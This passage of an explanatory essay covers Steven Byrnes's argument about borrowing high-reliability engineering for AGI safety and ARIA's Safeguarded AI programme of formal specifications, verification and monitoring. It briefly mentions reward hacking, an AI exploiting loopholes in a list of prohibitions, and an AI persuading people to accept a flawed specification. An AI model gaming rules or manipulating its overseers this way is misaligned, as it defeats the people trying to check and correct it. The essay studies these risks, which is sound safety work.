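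The limit therefore works best for problems with one checkable answer, and the first commenter asks what share of economically valuable work fits that description. Most teaching, advice and negotiation would not, because influencing people is part of the task.

### Lessons from high-reliability engineering

In 2022 Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called for hundreds of pages of specifications describing how AI should behave in different applications. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a response by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who worked for years alongside engineers building equipment such as a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

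Those engineers knew exactly what the equipment had to do and under what conditions. Their models predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and they compared the predictions with detailed measurements from many tests. The sensor worked on its first flight, although nobody could have tested it inside the sun's atmosphere.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that can found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have specified how to run Amazon's cloud computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things its designers had not foreseen, so they could not specify its actions in detail.

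Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AI must not do, because an AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI reliably follows the spirit of the rules, "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

The first half of this answer fits the evidence on reward hacking. The second goes too far, because even a well-meaning reader may not know what the writers want. For example, a more detailed rule could tell a language model whether to put honesty or kindness first when they conflict. The stress test found many cases that need this kind of clarification, although added detail cannot make an AI care about the intent behind the rules.

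One commenter suggests borrowing from Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents. Engineers would specify the unwanted outcomes and the states in which outside events could cause them, rather than everything a system does. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, they would specify that it should never be outdoors in a thunderstorm. This shortens the specification, but somebody still has to anticipate the outside events, such as lightning, that could cause the unwanted outcomes.

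Another commenter argues for high reliability on much narrower tasks. Byrnes compares this to proving that a car is safe on a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. Safe tests of an advanced AI will differ greatly from the world where it eventually acts, so engineers need to understand the system well enough to predict what will happen there.

Byrnes still considers the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, and says he does not know how to write such a specification.

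Byrnes and Ammann disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A grid controller has a known job in a fairly well-understood environment, and Ammann does not claim that the method would work for an AI entrepreneur. They still disagree about how much safety can be gained from systems with bounded tasks, given the enormous commercial incentive to build systems like the AI entrepreneur.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

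The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put this approach into practice through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple first directed. Its original plan was to build a gatekeeper. AI systems would help experts write the world model and specification, other AI systems would search for proofs, and a machine-learning team would train controllers that were easy to verify.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The no-crash proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries in 2026 support that expectation. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems, such as those that run power grids.

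Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million once reserved for machine learning now funds tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

This change makes specification easier, because "only authorised messages get through" is much simpler to formalise than "nobody comes to harm". However, a firewall that blocked everything would also satisfy the first property.

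As AI takes over the writing of proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme plans several tools for this part of the work:

- Elicitation tools would help people to state their goals and assumptions, including knowledge that they have never put into words or that several groups hold between them.
- Auditing tools would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a draft.
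- Monitoring tools would compare observations with the world model while a system runs.

The auditing tools could find the kind of revealing case that people missed in the capture-the-flag experiments. Monitoring can detect when the world model makes a wrong prediction, but not when the specification omits a kind of harm that the model does not represent.

The programme also has to settle how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Ammann wants affected groups to deliberate about this, and proposes combining their preferences with mathematical bargaining methods, even where those preferences are only partly known. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy are working on how specifications connect to society's values.

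The method of combining preferences can matter as much as the preferences themselves. If one group accepts a yearly risk of one in 1,000 and another accepts one in 100,000, the ordinary average is about one in 2,000, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one in 10,000. Either figure limits only the harms that the specification counts, so the groups also need to deliberate about which harms to include.

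Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The thesis presents this demanding standard as a goal for the programme, not a result. It also leaves open how much its tools depend on the reliability of the AI using them. Although a proof checker can reject a false proof, it cannot reject a specification that an AI has persuaded people to accept.

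The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA reports that in one early project, researchers are working with industrial partners on AI that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. "On time" is easy to specify for a single delivery, but for a whole supply chain, the designers must also decide which patients can wait when drugs run short.
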